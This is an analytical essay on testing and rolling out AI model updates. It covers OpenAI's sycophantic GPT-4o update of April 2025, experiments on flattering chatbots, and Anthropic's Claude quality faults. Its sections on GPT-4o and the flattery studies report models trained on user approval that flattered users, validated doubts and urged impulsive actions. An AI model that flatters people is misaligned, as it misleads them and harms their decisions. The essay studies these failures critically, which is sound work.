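The experiment doesn't isolate the delay, so it can't establish that late answers make canaries ineffective. The researchers removed the canary only when answers were late, and when they shortened the delay for the full policy, results improved on some streams and got worse on others. Removing the canary also removed every rollback, because the policy could roll back only during a canary. The policy without a canary also retrained more often, so its advantage can reverse when retraining is expensive.

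The result transfers poorly to language models for other reasons. The old model in these streams was usually deteriorating, so each rejected replacement had a downside. Last month's chatbot is usually about as good today as it was then, and keeping it for another week does little harm. The experiment also counted every wrong prediction equally, whereas one reply that encourages a suicide matters more than thousands of slightly better recipes. The researchers say their rankings may change if some errors count more than others. Every record also eventually got a correct answer to compare with the prediction, which a chatbot's operator can't expect for every reply.

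One problem that the canary's designers faced does carry over to chatbots. While correct answers are missing, a simple rule would be to roll back any new model that often disagrees with the old one. The designers rejected this rule because, after a real change in the world, a good new model may disagree with the outdated one on almost every record. Similarly, a firm can measure within minutes how much the answers of two chatbot versions differ, but it can't tell from this which answers are better.

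### Who is harmed, and by which version

Suppose a new version badly harms one user in 100,000. A random million users would include about ten such cases, but a first stage of 5,000 employees has only about a 5% chance of including one. The real chance is probably lower, because employees know how the product works and have colleagues to talk to. Some victims can't be in the cohort. If a chatbot helps somebody write a convincing false accusation, the person accused may never have used the chatbot.

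The best reply is to look for rare cases on purpose. Because distress is so rare in live traffic, OpenAI also tests its models before release on conversations it selects as likely to produce bad answers. On more than 1,000 such conversations about mental health, its automated grader judged the updated GPT-5 compliant with the company's guidelines 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. A difference that large would show up in a few dozen conversations. However, these tests can cover only dangers OpenAI has already thought of, and they measure compliance with its guidelines, not what later happens to a user.

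Attribution is difficult because when a person has a breakdown after months of talking to a chatbot, nobody can say with confidence what would have happened without the latest update, or without the chatbot. Random assignment handles this problem well. If breakdowns are more common in a random canary group than in its control group, and the gap is too large to be due to chance, the new version caused the excess, even if nobody can explain any individual case.

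That argument requires the two groups to stay separate. Google points out that a response from the canary can alter the user's next request, which may then go to the control. In a chatbot, a flattering reply from the new version stays in the conversation, and the old version may build on it the next day. The firm would then attribute part of the new version's harm to the old one, and the measured difference between them would shrink. Giving each user the same version on every visit, as in Hodgson's example of the games team, removes most of this problem. Consistent assignment doesn't help when people in the control group read what the canary wrote, as they can with Grok's public replies on X.

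A rollback is also less complete for a semantic harm. It stops the new version from producing more bad answers, but it doesn't undo the beliefs users have formed or the decisions they have made, and some decisions are irreversible. The old version may also receive the bad conversation as context and continue from it.

### Silent faults in ordinary software

Bugs in ordinary software break the same assumptions, so one can argue that language models differ only in degree. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had a bug that inserted pieces of its servers' memory into web pages, which could include passwords and cookies from unrelated sites (Cloudflare, 2017). At its worst, the bug affected about one request in 3.3 million. At that rate, a canary receiving 5% of a service's 1,000 requests per second would leak data about once every 18 hours. The leak could have begun in September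 2016, and Cloudflare learned of it the following February from a security researcher at Google. InfoQ's *Cloudbleed Cloudflare Leak* (2017) cites the security expert Troy Hunt, who compared the odds to winning a lottery, but with no way to "check your ticket" and find out whether you were affected.

The fix also did not fully reverse the harm. Cloudflare turned off the feature responsible for most of the leaks within 47 minutes of receiving the details, but search engines had already saved some of the leaked data. The company found that data at 770 web addresses and had the search engines delete it.

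Damage to stored data can take even longer to discover. Google's *Data Integrity* describes a review of 19 data recovery efforts at the company. The hardest cases involved small-scale corruption or deletion discovered weeks or months after the faulty software was released. Error budgets don't suit this kind of fault either. A service that answers 99.99% of requests is very reliable, but a 2-gigabyte file with 99.99% of its bytes intact can contain 200 kilobytes of corrupted data, which is usually enough to make it unusable.

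The defender is right that the difference is one of degree for these cases and for many wrong answers from chatbots. Late, rare and invisible faults existed long before language models. Once Cloudflare understood its bug, its engineers added an exact test that logged an error whenever the program tried to read past the end of its data, which is always a mistake. Similarly, Google can compare a damaged record with a backup, and a verifier can compare a factual claim with a reliable document.

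Flattery is harder to detect automatically. A rule that looks for the words "trust your instincts" can't separate good advice from encouragement of a delusion, and even clinicians who read the whole exchange disagree in about a quarter of cases. Engineers can't write the equivalent of Cloudflare's check until somebody decides which answers count as failures.

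## When users prefer the worse version: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

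OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. But OpenAI did not count sycophantic answers in any of its checks before launch, and the users who tried the new version liked it.

### What OpenAI checked

OpenAI ran four kinds of check on the update:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
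| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | Experienced staff talking to the model and judging how it behaved | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | No reason to stop the launch |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, from a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

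The A/B test was the only check that used real traffic. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that the company made many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. A version known internally as HH stood out. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

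OpenAI then had to decide whether to withhold an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how specific the testers' complaint was. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the launch. A member of that team said that HH had felt off, and the team found it too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. If that is right, management had a complaint specific enough that someone could have counted instances of the behavior within days. Anthropic,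 a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

### From launch to rollback

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Users began complaining right away. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear the model was not behaving as intended.

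Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the quickest way to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning everyone to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Most users therefore had the new version for three or four days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first, shorter report.

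Oddly, the public objected within hours to a version that had just won an A/B test. One likely reason is that the loudest critics were not typical users, and average ratings may have stayed high throughout. Another is that people could now compare the model's responses. If the model tells someone in a small test that his idea is brilliant, he has no reason to doubt it, but when thousands of people post the same praise for silly ideas, he can see that the praise has little to do with his idea.

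OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, a version from late March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which included GG. OpenAI chose GG over an older version because the older one would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. GG was presumably also the control in the A/B test, since it was the version then in use. In that case the test compared a very flattering model with a fairly flattering one, and even a good measure of sycophancy would have needed an absolute limit to show that both were unacceptable.

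### How separate improvements may have combined

OpenAI updates a model like GPT-4o in two steps. It first trains the model on examples of ideal answers. Then the model answers many prompts, and OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Their relative weights determine what the model learns.

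The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from earlier conversations) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had tested many of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

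OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but a simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the total reward is

(1 − *w*) × main score + *w* × approval score.

When *w* is 0.2, the honest answer scores 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66. Raising *w* to 0.4 puts the flattering answer ahead, 0.72 to 0.68. The order changes when *w* passes one third. If two adjustments each add 0.2 to the effective weight of approval, an engineer who tests them separately will find each one harmless and approve both, but together they teach the model to flatter.

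The cause remains somewhat uncertain. OpenAI said memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined HH concluded that its training had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. In both accounts, user approval is a large part of the problem, and the A/B test measured approval too.

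### Why a larger test would not have helped

The A/B test measured which version users preferred, as it was designed to, and the result was probably correct. OpenAI's mistake was to treat that preference as evidence that the version was better for users.

Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 52% of the new version's rated answers and 50% of the old version's. With 1,000 ratings for each version, chance typically moves the difference by about 2.2 percentage points, so it could easily explain the lead. With 100,000 ratings for each, chance typically moves the difference by only about 0.2 points, so the lead is almost certainly real, and the larger test would have made OpenAI more confident in its wrong decision to release the update.

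The measured lead has three parts:

gain from better answers + gain from flattery + chance.

More data shrinks only the last part. A longer test would have the same weakness unless users grew tired of the flattery during it.

Two features of OpenAI's process made the flattery harder to catch. OpenAI trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings and then counted those ratings in the A/B test, so a model that pleased users without helping them would do well in both. OpenAI also chose the update from several candidates. Ranking candidates by user approval tends to favor one with an unusually large gain from flattery, so the A/B test may have helped select a flattering model as well as failing to stop it.

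### The precedent at Bing

Search engines had the same problem more than a decade earlier. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an A/B test at Microsoft's Bing in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10%, and revenue per user by over 30%. Bing's executives judged its long-term progress by its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so the broken version looked like a large improvement by those standards.

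People who did not find what they wanted searched again, and people clicked on more advertisements because the ads looked more relevant beside the bad results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, earns more at first, and then loses customers.

They split Bing's monthly queries into three factors:

users × sessions per user × queries per session,

where a session ends after 30 minutes without activity. An A/B test fixes the number of users in each group, so it can't show whether a version attracts more of them. Queries per session should usually fall when the search engine improves, provided people are finding what they need and not giving up. That leaves sessions per user as the number to increase, because satisfied people come back more often. If somebody normally has ten sessions a month with two queries in each, the bug might raise the total from 20 queries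 to 22. If the bad results later cut the sessions to eight, the total falls below 18.

Linden (2012), commenting on the Bing paper, recalls that pop-up ads won A/B tests at Amazon because they raised revenue in the very short term. The ads stayed up for months before his colleagues could show that they were making customers less happy and eventually hurting revenue.

Bing's solution of measuring return visits would not have helped OpenAI, because users of HH were more likely to return each day. Kohavi and colleagues assume that people come back to a search engine because it helped them, which is reasonable when they can tell whether they found the page they wanted. People who ask a chatbot for marriage advice have no such check, and may return because it took their side. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to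 long-term satisfaction. That should catch flattery that people tire of, but some people may stay satisfied with it for years.

### What experiments on flattery have found

Since the incident, researchers have tested whether people prefer flattering answers and how such answers affect them. The largest of these studies, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, in *Science*), first tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

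They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, as a user in an A/B test sees only one version.

Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. But after those chats they were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted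 fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

These figures probably overstate what a single update could do. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral group, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as support. The difference between HH and GG was much smaller than the difference between endorsement and disapproval. Participants also reported their intentions, and nobody checked whether they later made up with the other person. But the flattering chatbot in the live experiment endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did, so its behaviour was not exaggerated.

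*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article, describes a later experiment with a similar result. Hall and Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that challenged them, or an ordinary one. People enjoyed the agreeable chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer messages that explained their thinking in more depth. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the agreeable one.

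*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) suggests a limit to how much flattery can gain. The researchers gave GPT-5.4-mini four personalities: its normal one, an "objective" one that put accuracy first, and two that were mildly or strongly sycophantic. After a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer, the objective version was right on 81.9% of questions, the normal one on 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one on 8.7%. The researchers then had 200 people each discuss three policy questions with one of the four versions.

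The objective version scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the normal one, and people also found it less respectful and less trustworthy. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the normal one. This differs a little from OpenAI's experience, where users preferred a more flattering version. OpenAI had far more users, so it could have detected a smaller preference, and those users may have liked HH's other improvements.

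Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed the tone of the answers as well as how often the model agreed, so some people may have disliked the objective version's tone. They also measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks. The flattery did not always do visible harm. People changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions, and in a separate test with 198 people writing emails, the final drafts were about equally good.

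The result is still a problem for any firm that rolls back updates when user approval clearly drops. If the current model flatters people, a more honest replacement will probably lower approval, and a clear drop would trigger a rollback to the flattering model.

Asking users directly about sycophancy might avoid this. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports experiments in which people rated chatbots for sycophancy, and gave highly sycophantic ones ratings 2.32 standard deviations above those of less sycophantic ones. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of a highly sycophantic bot would exceed a random rating of a less sycophantic one about 95% of the time. People can evidently recognise strong flattery when asked to look for it. But many of the people flattered by Cheng and colleagues' chatbot called it "objective", "fair" or "honest", so a firm can't rely on users to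 notice without being asked. OpenAI could have asked a few thousand people in its A/B test to rate the model for sycophancy.

### What OpenAI promised and what it has done

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as sycophancy, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It said it would give more weight to spot checks, test directly for sycophancy, improve its A/B tests, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In some cases, it would also add an "alpha" stage, in which volunteers try a new version and comment on it before launch.

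The alpha stage is probably the weakest of these measures. Volunteers can explain what bothers them, which a thumbs-up button doesn't allow, but people who sign up to try new versions of ChatGPT are likely to be unusually fond of it. The same is likely true of Tesla's early-access drivers and their cars.

Measuring sycophancy directly is a much better remedy, and OpenAI had adopted it by August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. On a fixed set of conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests, the kind of test that had missed it in April. In a random sample of answers, it found 69% less sycophancy among free users and 75% less among paying users.

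If OpenAI uses similar graders to train and test the model, the model may learn to avoid the flattery that the graders detect while still flattering people in subtler ways, which would repeat the problem with thumbs-up ratings. Evidence from outside OpenAI helps check for this. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Stanford psychiatrists who worked with the charity Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it could still miss harmful patterns in long conversations.

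OpenAI has also become more open about small changes. In January 2026 OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced a change to the system prompt that made the default personality more conversational. OpenAI updated its default model on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress, and more than three weeks later, on 27 October, it published safety results for both the old and new versions in *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). Updates can still surprise outside testers. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional users, tested the same API twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed.

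Whether the new review has ever stopped a launch is harder to tell, since a company has little reason to announce a version it withheld. The commercial pressure has continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A review that can block a popular version is most useful under such pressure, but also hardest to enforce.

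### Should testers be able to overrule users?

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared OpenAI's report to a good outage review, but thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over testers' vibe checks. One objection is that letting a few testers overrule users replaces the users' choice with the company's taste.

This objection has a lot of merit. Firms run A/B tests because their experts are bad at predicting what will work. Kohavi and colleagues report that only about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the intended measure. A small team in San Francisco is also unlikely to share the tastes of 500 million people, and OpenAI says that no single default can suit them all. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of users' discussions, reports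 that some users described ChatGPT's sycophancy as a source of emotional support that they could afford or reach, while about 9% of the discussions expressed serious concern about it.

However, OpenAI's testers were describing the model rather than predicting what users would do, as Microsoft's experts were. The testers could be wrong about what users would like and still be right that the model praised people too much. The objection also assumes that users made an informed choice, but people in an A/B test don't know how the other version would have answered, and someone who mistakes flattery for an objective opinion hasn't chosen to be flattered. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other quality they wanted from AI. Flattery also affects people who had no say in the test, such as the friend who never gets an apology.

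Users' taste should probably still decide how warm a model sounds. Cheng and colleagues gave some replies a friendly, human style and others a neutral, machine-like one, and the style made no significant difference to how far flattery changed people's judgement. A firm could therefore let people choose a warm tone without letting the model tell them that they are always right. OpenAI already lets users adjust ChatGPT's warmth. When it replaced its default model in May 2026, it also let paying customers keep the previous one for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). But a model may become more agreeable when a user asks it to be warmer, so the firm would have to test each warmth setting for sycophancy.

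A veto is also easier to defend if it is temporary and the testers have to say what is wrong. Suppose they complain that a new version praises ordinary ideas. The firm could take 500 answers from each version, hide which version wrote them, and have people outside the team mark unearned praise. If these reviewers find it in 30% of the new answers and 15% of the old ones, the difference is almost six times what chance would typically produce, and the launch should wait. If they find no difference, the veto lapses. This would have delayed the April 2025 update by perhaps a few days, while users kept the version they already had.

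Such a count can't show how much praise is too much. To judge that, the firm needs a standard it wrote before seeing the results, and OpenAI had one in its Model Spec. The Model Spec is still the company's own view of how a chatbot should behave, but it is public, so users can read and dispute it, unlike a tester's private impression.

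## Quality faults hidden in normal variation: two Claude incidents

OpenAI knew which update had made ChatGPT flatter people and withdrew it within days. Anthropic has twice had a harder problem, in which users rightly complained that Claude had got worse but the company's engineers could not tell for weeks which change was responsible.

Complaints alone are weak evidence, because users of every popular model complain that it is deteriorating. NinjaHawk (2026), in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, writes that people are usually impressed for a week or two after a release and then start to suspect the company of cutting costs. Others reply that users are only noticing limitations that were always there. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, notes that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded.

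Chance alone gives many users a bad week. Suppose programmers each give a model 20 tasks a week and it fails 10% of the time. The average programmer sees two failures, but about 4% see five or more. With a million users, that is over 40,000 people a week, even when nothing has changed.

A fault that produces errors is much easier to handle than one that lowers quality. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) announced at 10:34 UTC on 27 November 2026 that engineers had found the cause of a rise in failed requests, and at 10:40 that they had deployed a fix. By contrast, the first quality fault described below lasted 30 days.

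### Three faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on chips made by Amazon, Google and NVIDIA. Customers can use the models through Anthropic or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, three separate faults in this infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse.

The first began on 5 August. Anthropic was preparing servers for requests with up to a million tokens of text, and its routing software started mistakenly sending some ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests to those servers. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests among servers, caused many more requests to be misrouted. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

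On 25 August, a wrong setting on the servers with Google's chips began corrupting tokens in Claude's output. The software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the answer, so a reply to an English question might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The remaining fault was in a compiler, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for the chips. Before picking each token of an answer, the software discards improbable candidates. The models are too large for one chip, so the software finds the most probable tokens by comparing results from many chips. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others more precise 32-bit numbers, so they could identify different tokens as the most probable, and sometimes the software dropped the most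 probable token altogether. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024.

On 26 August, engineers removed the workaround and deployed a rewrite that they believed fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had also been hiding a fault in a faster, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. This method returned completely wrong results for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chips process together). Anthropic confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

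This fault was very hard to reproduce. The same prompt could fail once and work the next time, so an engineer who reran a request that a user had reported might get a good answer. The fault could also appear or disappear depending on which operations ran beforehand or whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic took several weeks to separate the causes. In its first notice, which Willison quotes, it attributed the problem to a single rollout that had affected Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, and said that engineers had rolled it back for that model. The dates match those of the token corruption, which lasted another five days on Sonnet 4. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) described two other faults and said the company was still investigating reports about Opus 4.1. Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list three days later and published a full account of all three faults on 17 September.

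### Why the canary groups and benchmarks missed them

Anthropic already deployed changes to small canary groups first, ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, and had engineers spot-check answers, but none of these checks caught the faults.

Anthropic says this is partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding benchmark usually checks whether the finished program passes its tests. If a stray token breaks a line of code, Claude may notice and repair it, and the program still passes. A user watching the same session sees the mistake and has to wait longer.

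Spot checks are unlikely to find a fault this rare. When 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, an engineer who reads 100 random answers has about a 45% chance of seeing no affected ones. Any affected answers the engineer does see may simply look mediocre.

The canary groups were also unlikely to reveal the faults, because a server that returns a poor answer still reports a success. A later change to how traffic reached servers already in use made the routing fault 20 times worse. A canary with light traffic may process requests in smaller batches than the full service does, and so never reach the batch sizes that trigger the compiler fault.

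Anthropic could see that complaints were increasing, but had no clear way to connect them to particular changes. Suppose Sonnet 4 gets a million requests a day, and users give a thumbs-down to 1% of normal answers and 2% of misrouted ones. With no misrouting, there are 10,000 thumbs-downs a day. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, there are 10,080, which is hard to distinguish from chance because chance alone typically moves the total by about 100. If 16% go to the wrong server, there are 11,600, which is clearly abnormal, but the total doesn't show the cause. Similarly, when negative reports jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the load-balancing change.

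Now suppose the firm stores each rating together with the type of server that produced the answer. The 8,000 misrouted requests would normally get 80 thumbs-downs, but they get 160. That difference is about nine times what chance would typically produce, so an engineer could find the fault on its first day. But somebody has to think of comparing server types, as well as chips, regions and app versions. Hundreds of comparisons will produce false alarms unless the firm sets a strict limit for each, but a difference this large would exceed any reasonable limit.

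Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not reported as feedback, so engineers often lacked the examples needed to reproduce a fault. The rules are probably worth the delay, since people tell chatbots about their health and their marriages. Engineers can still record which server produced an answer without anyone reading it, and a grader can score answers without showing them to an engineer.

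User reports also conflicted. The routing fault affected fewer than one request in 250,000 on Google's cloud service and peaked at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's, so many customers who said Claude was working normally were right too.

### Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

Six months later, users of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, began to complain. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the tool and related products. The changes did not affect the company's API, which other firms' software uses to access the models.

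| Change | In force | Purpose | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Claude seemed less intelligent |
| Old reasoning deleted when a user returned after an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper resumption | Claude kept forgetting why it had done things |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Shorter answers | Worse code |

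Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it answers. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent and much faster for most tasks, so the company made it the default and explained why in a message inside the tool. When users complained, Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium. Anthropic eventually restored the old default and called the change "the wrong tradeoff". Like Tesla's rolling stops, the change did what its designers intended, and a canary that measured response time would have shown an improvement.

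The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that Claude can see why it made each edit. It also relies on a cache so that the service doesn't have to process the same text again. The cached text expires after a long break, and the service then has to reprocess the whole conversation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an extreme case described by Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team. A user with 900,000 tokens of conversation takes an hour's break, and the next message uses up a significant part of the usage limit.

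Anthropic intended to delete the old reasoning once, when the user came back. Instead, the program deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude continued to work but became forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The company needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

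Unlike the other two changes, this one affected ordinary measurements. The deletions kept changing the conversation, so the cache stopped working and the service had to process more text each time. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly early. Engineers would probably have found the bug within a day if they had compared cache failures in resumed sessions between the old and new versions.

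The length limits were instructions for Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls (requests such as running a command or opening a file) and at most 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic added them because Opus 4.7, its new model, tended to be wordy. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. After the complaints, engineers ran ablations, removing one line of the prompt at a time and repeating the tests with a broader set of evaluations. In one evaluation, the limits caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

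Anthropic does not give a margin of error for that figure, and a firm that runs many evaluations should expect one of them to show a drop by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation when two models show the same drop. Deleting two sentences from a prompt also has almost no downside, so Anthropic had no reason to wait for stronger evidence.

### Why staff saw a different product

Many Anthropic employees who used Claude Code were running builds for testing new features rather than the version customers had. An unrelated internal experiment with message queues made the deletion bug harder to reproduce. So did a change to how the tool displayed Claude's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. As a result, engineers missed the bug even when they tested the public build.

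Employees are a poor sample of the public. Here they were also testing different software, so Anthropic could learn little about the customers' version even from thousands of hours of trouble-free use. It is still useful for staff to try new features early, but a firm needs a separate stage in which other staff use exactly what it is about to release, with no experiments running.

Testers also have to use the product the way customers do. Anthropic calls an idle session a "corner case", and idle sessions may be a small share of all sessions. Willison (2026) singled out this fault in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Devtake's *Anthropic admits three Claude Code bugs quietly tanked quality for six weeks* reports that he had 11 active sessions open when he read about it and did much of his prompting in old ones. Someone who works this way would encounter the bug regularly.

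Outsiders also had trouble identifying the cause. InfoQ describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing first, and that it was reasoning less deeply. Those symptoms fit the causes Anthropic later identified. But in February Anthropic had also begun hiding Claude's reasoning from users. Cherny (bcherny on Hacker News) told her that this changed only the display. According to *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026), the change also kept the full reasoning out of the transcripts on users' computers. Anyone judging the amount of reasoning from those transcripts could therefore have seen a decline even if there was none. The shift towards editing first is better evidence, because hiding the reasoning does not affect the order of Claude's actions.

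Anthropic's list of three causes may be incomplete. bcherny read five transcripts from another user and found that every request had used high effort, so the lower default could not be to blame. He suspected "adaptive thinking", a feature that lets the model decide how long to reason on each turn. On the turns where Claude had invented facts, such as the version number of a payment service's API, it had not reasoned at all. Anthropic's report does not mention this problem, but five transcripts from one person can't show how common it was.

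### When several changes overlap

Google strongly advises firms to run one canary at a time, but a busy AI company can't easily follow that advice. *How we made claude.ai 3x faster in two weeks* (Wang, Attard and G., 2026) describes a sprint in August 2026 in which Anthropic shipped 3,000 changes to make its apps faster. That is more than 200 a day, and testing them one at a time for a day each would have taken over eight years. Engineers can manage overlapping changes when the goal is speed, which they can measure precisely within minutes, but overlap is much harder to manage when the effect is a small loss of quality.

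A good change can hide a bad one released with it. Anthropic released the length limits on the same day as Opus 4.7. Suppose a new model scores five points higher than the old one with the same prompt, and a new prompt lowers the score by three. A firm that compares only the old model and prompt with the new pair will see a two-point gain and conclude that nothing is wrong. It has to run the new model with the old prompt as well to find the loss.

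Random assignment can separate changes that go out together, provided the firm assigns each change independently. Suppose it gives change A to a random half of users and change B to another random half, chosen without regard to the first. That produces four groups. If each group receives 10,000 answers, the numbers of bad ones might be:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 200 | 400 |
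| With A | 200 | 400 |

Change B doubled the number of bad answers, and change A is harmless. If the firm had given both changes to the same half of users, it would have seen 400 bad answers in that half and 200 in the other, with no way to tell which change caused the increase.

This works less well if two changes are harmless separately but harmful together. The harmful combination is still easy to spot with only two changes, because the four groups would have, say, 200, 200, 200 and 600 bad answers. But ten changes produce 1,024 combinations, and most groups would be too small to measure. This is a practical concern, because Anthropic says the length limits hurt quality "in combination with other prompt changes".

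Overlapping faults also make it hard to tell whether a fix has worked. Anthropic restored high reasoning effort on 7 April, but the deletion bug remained until 10 April. A user who resumed an old session on 8 April would still have found Claude forgetful, and might reasonably have concluded that reasoning effort had never been the problem.

### Users who meet the same fault repeatedly

In the 2025 incident, Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had answered a user's request, it was likely to answer the follow-up messages too. No more than 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted in any hour, but about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, and some of them were affected much more than others.

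An average over requests can't show whether bad answers are concentrated among a few users. Suppose 1,000 users each send 100 requests, and 0.8% of the total, or 800 requests, go to the wrong server. If the software picks those requests at random, about 550 users get at least one bad answer, but only one or two get five or more. If routing is completely sticky, eight users get only bad answers and the other 992 get none. The average is 0.8% in both cases. Most people would find one bad answer in a hundred a minor nuisance, but the eight users would find the product useless.

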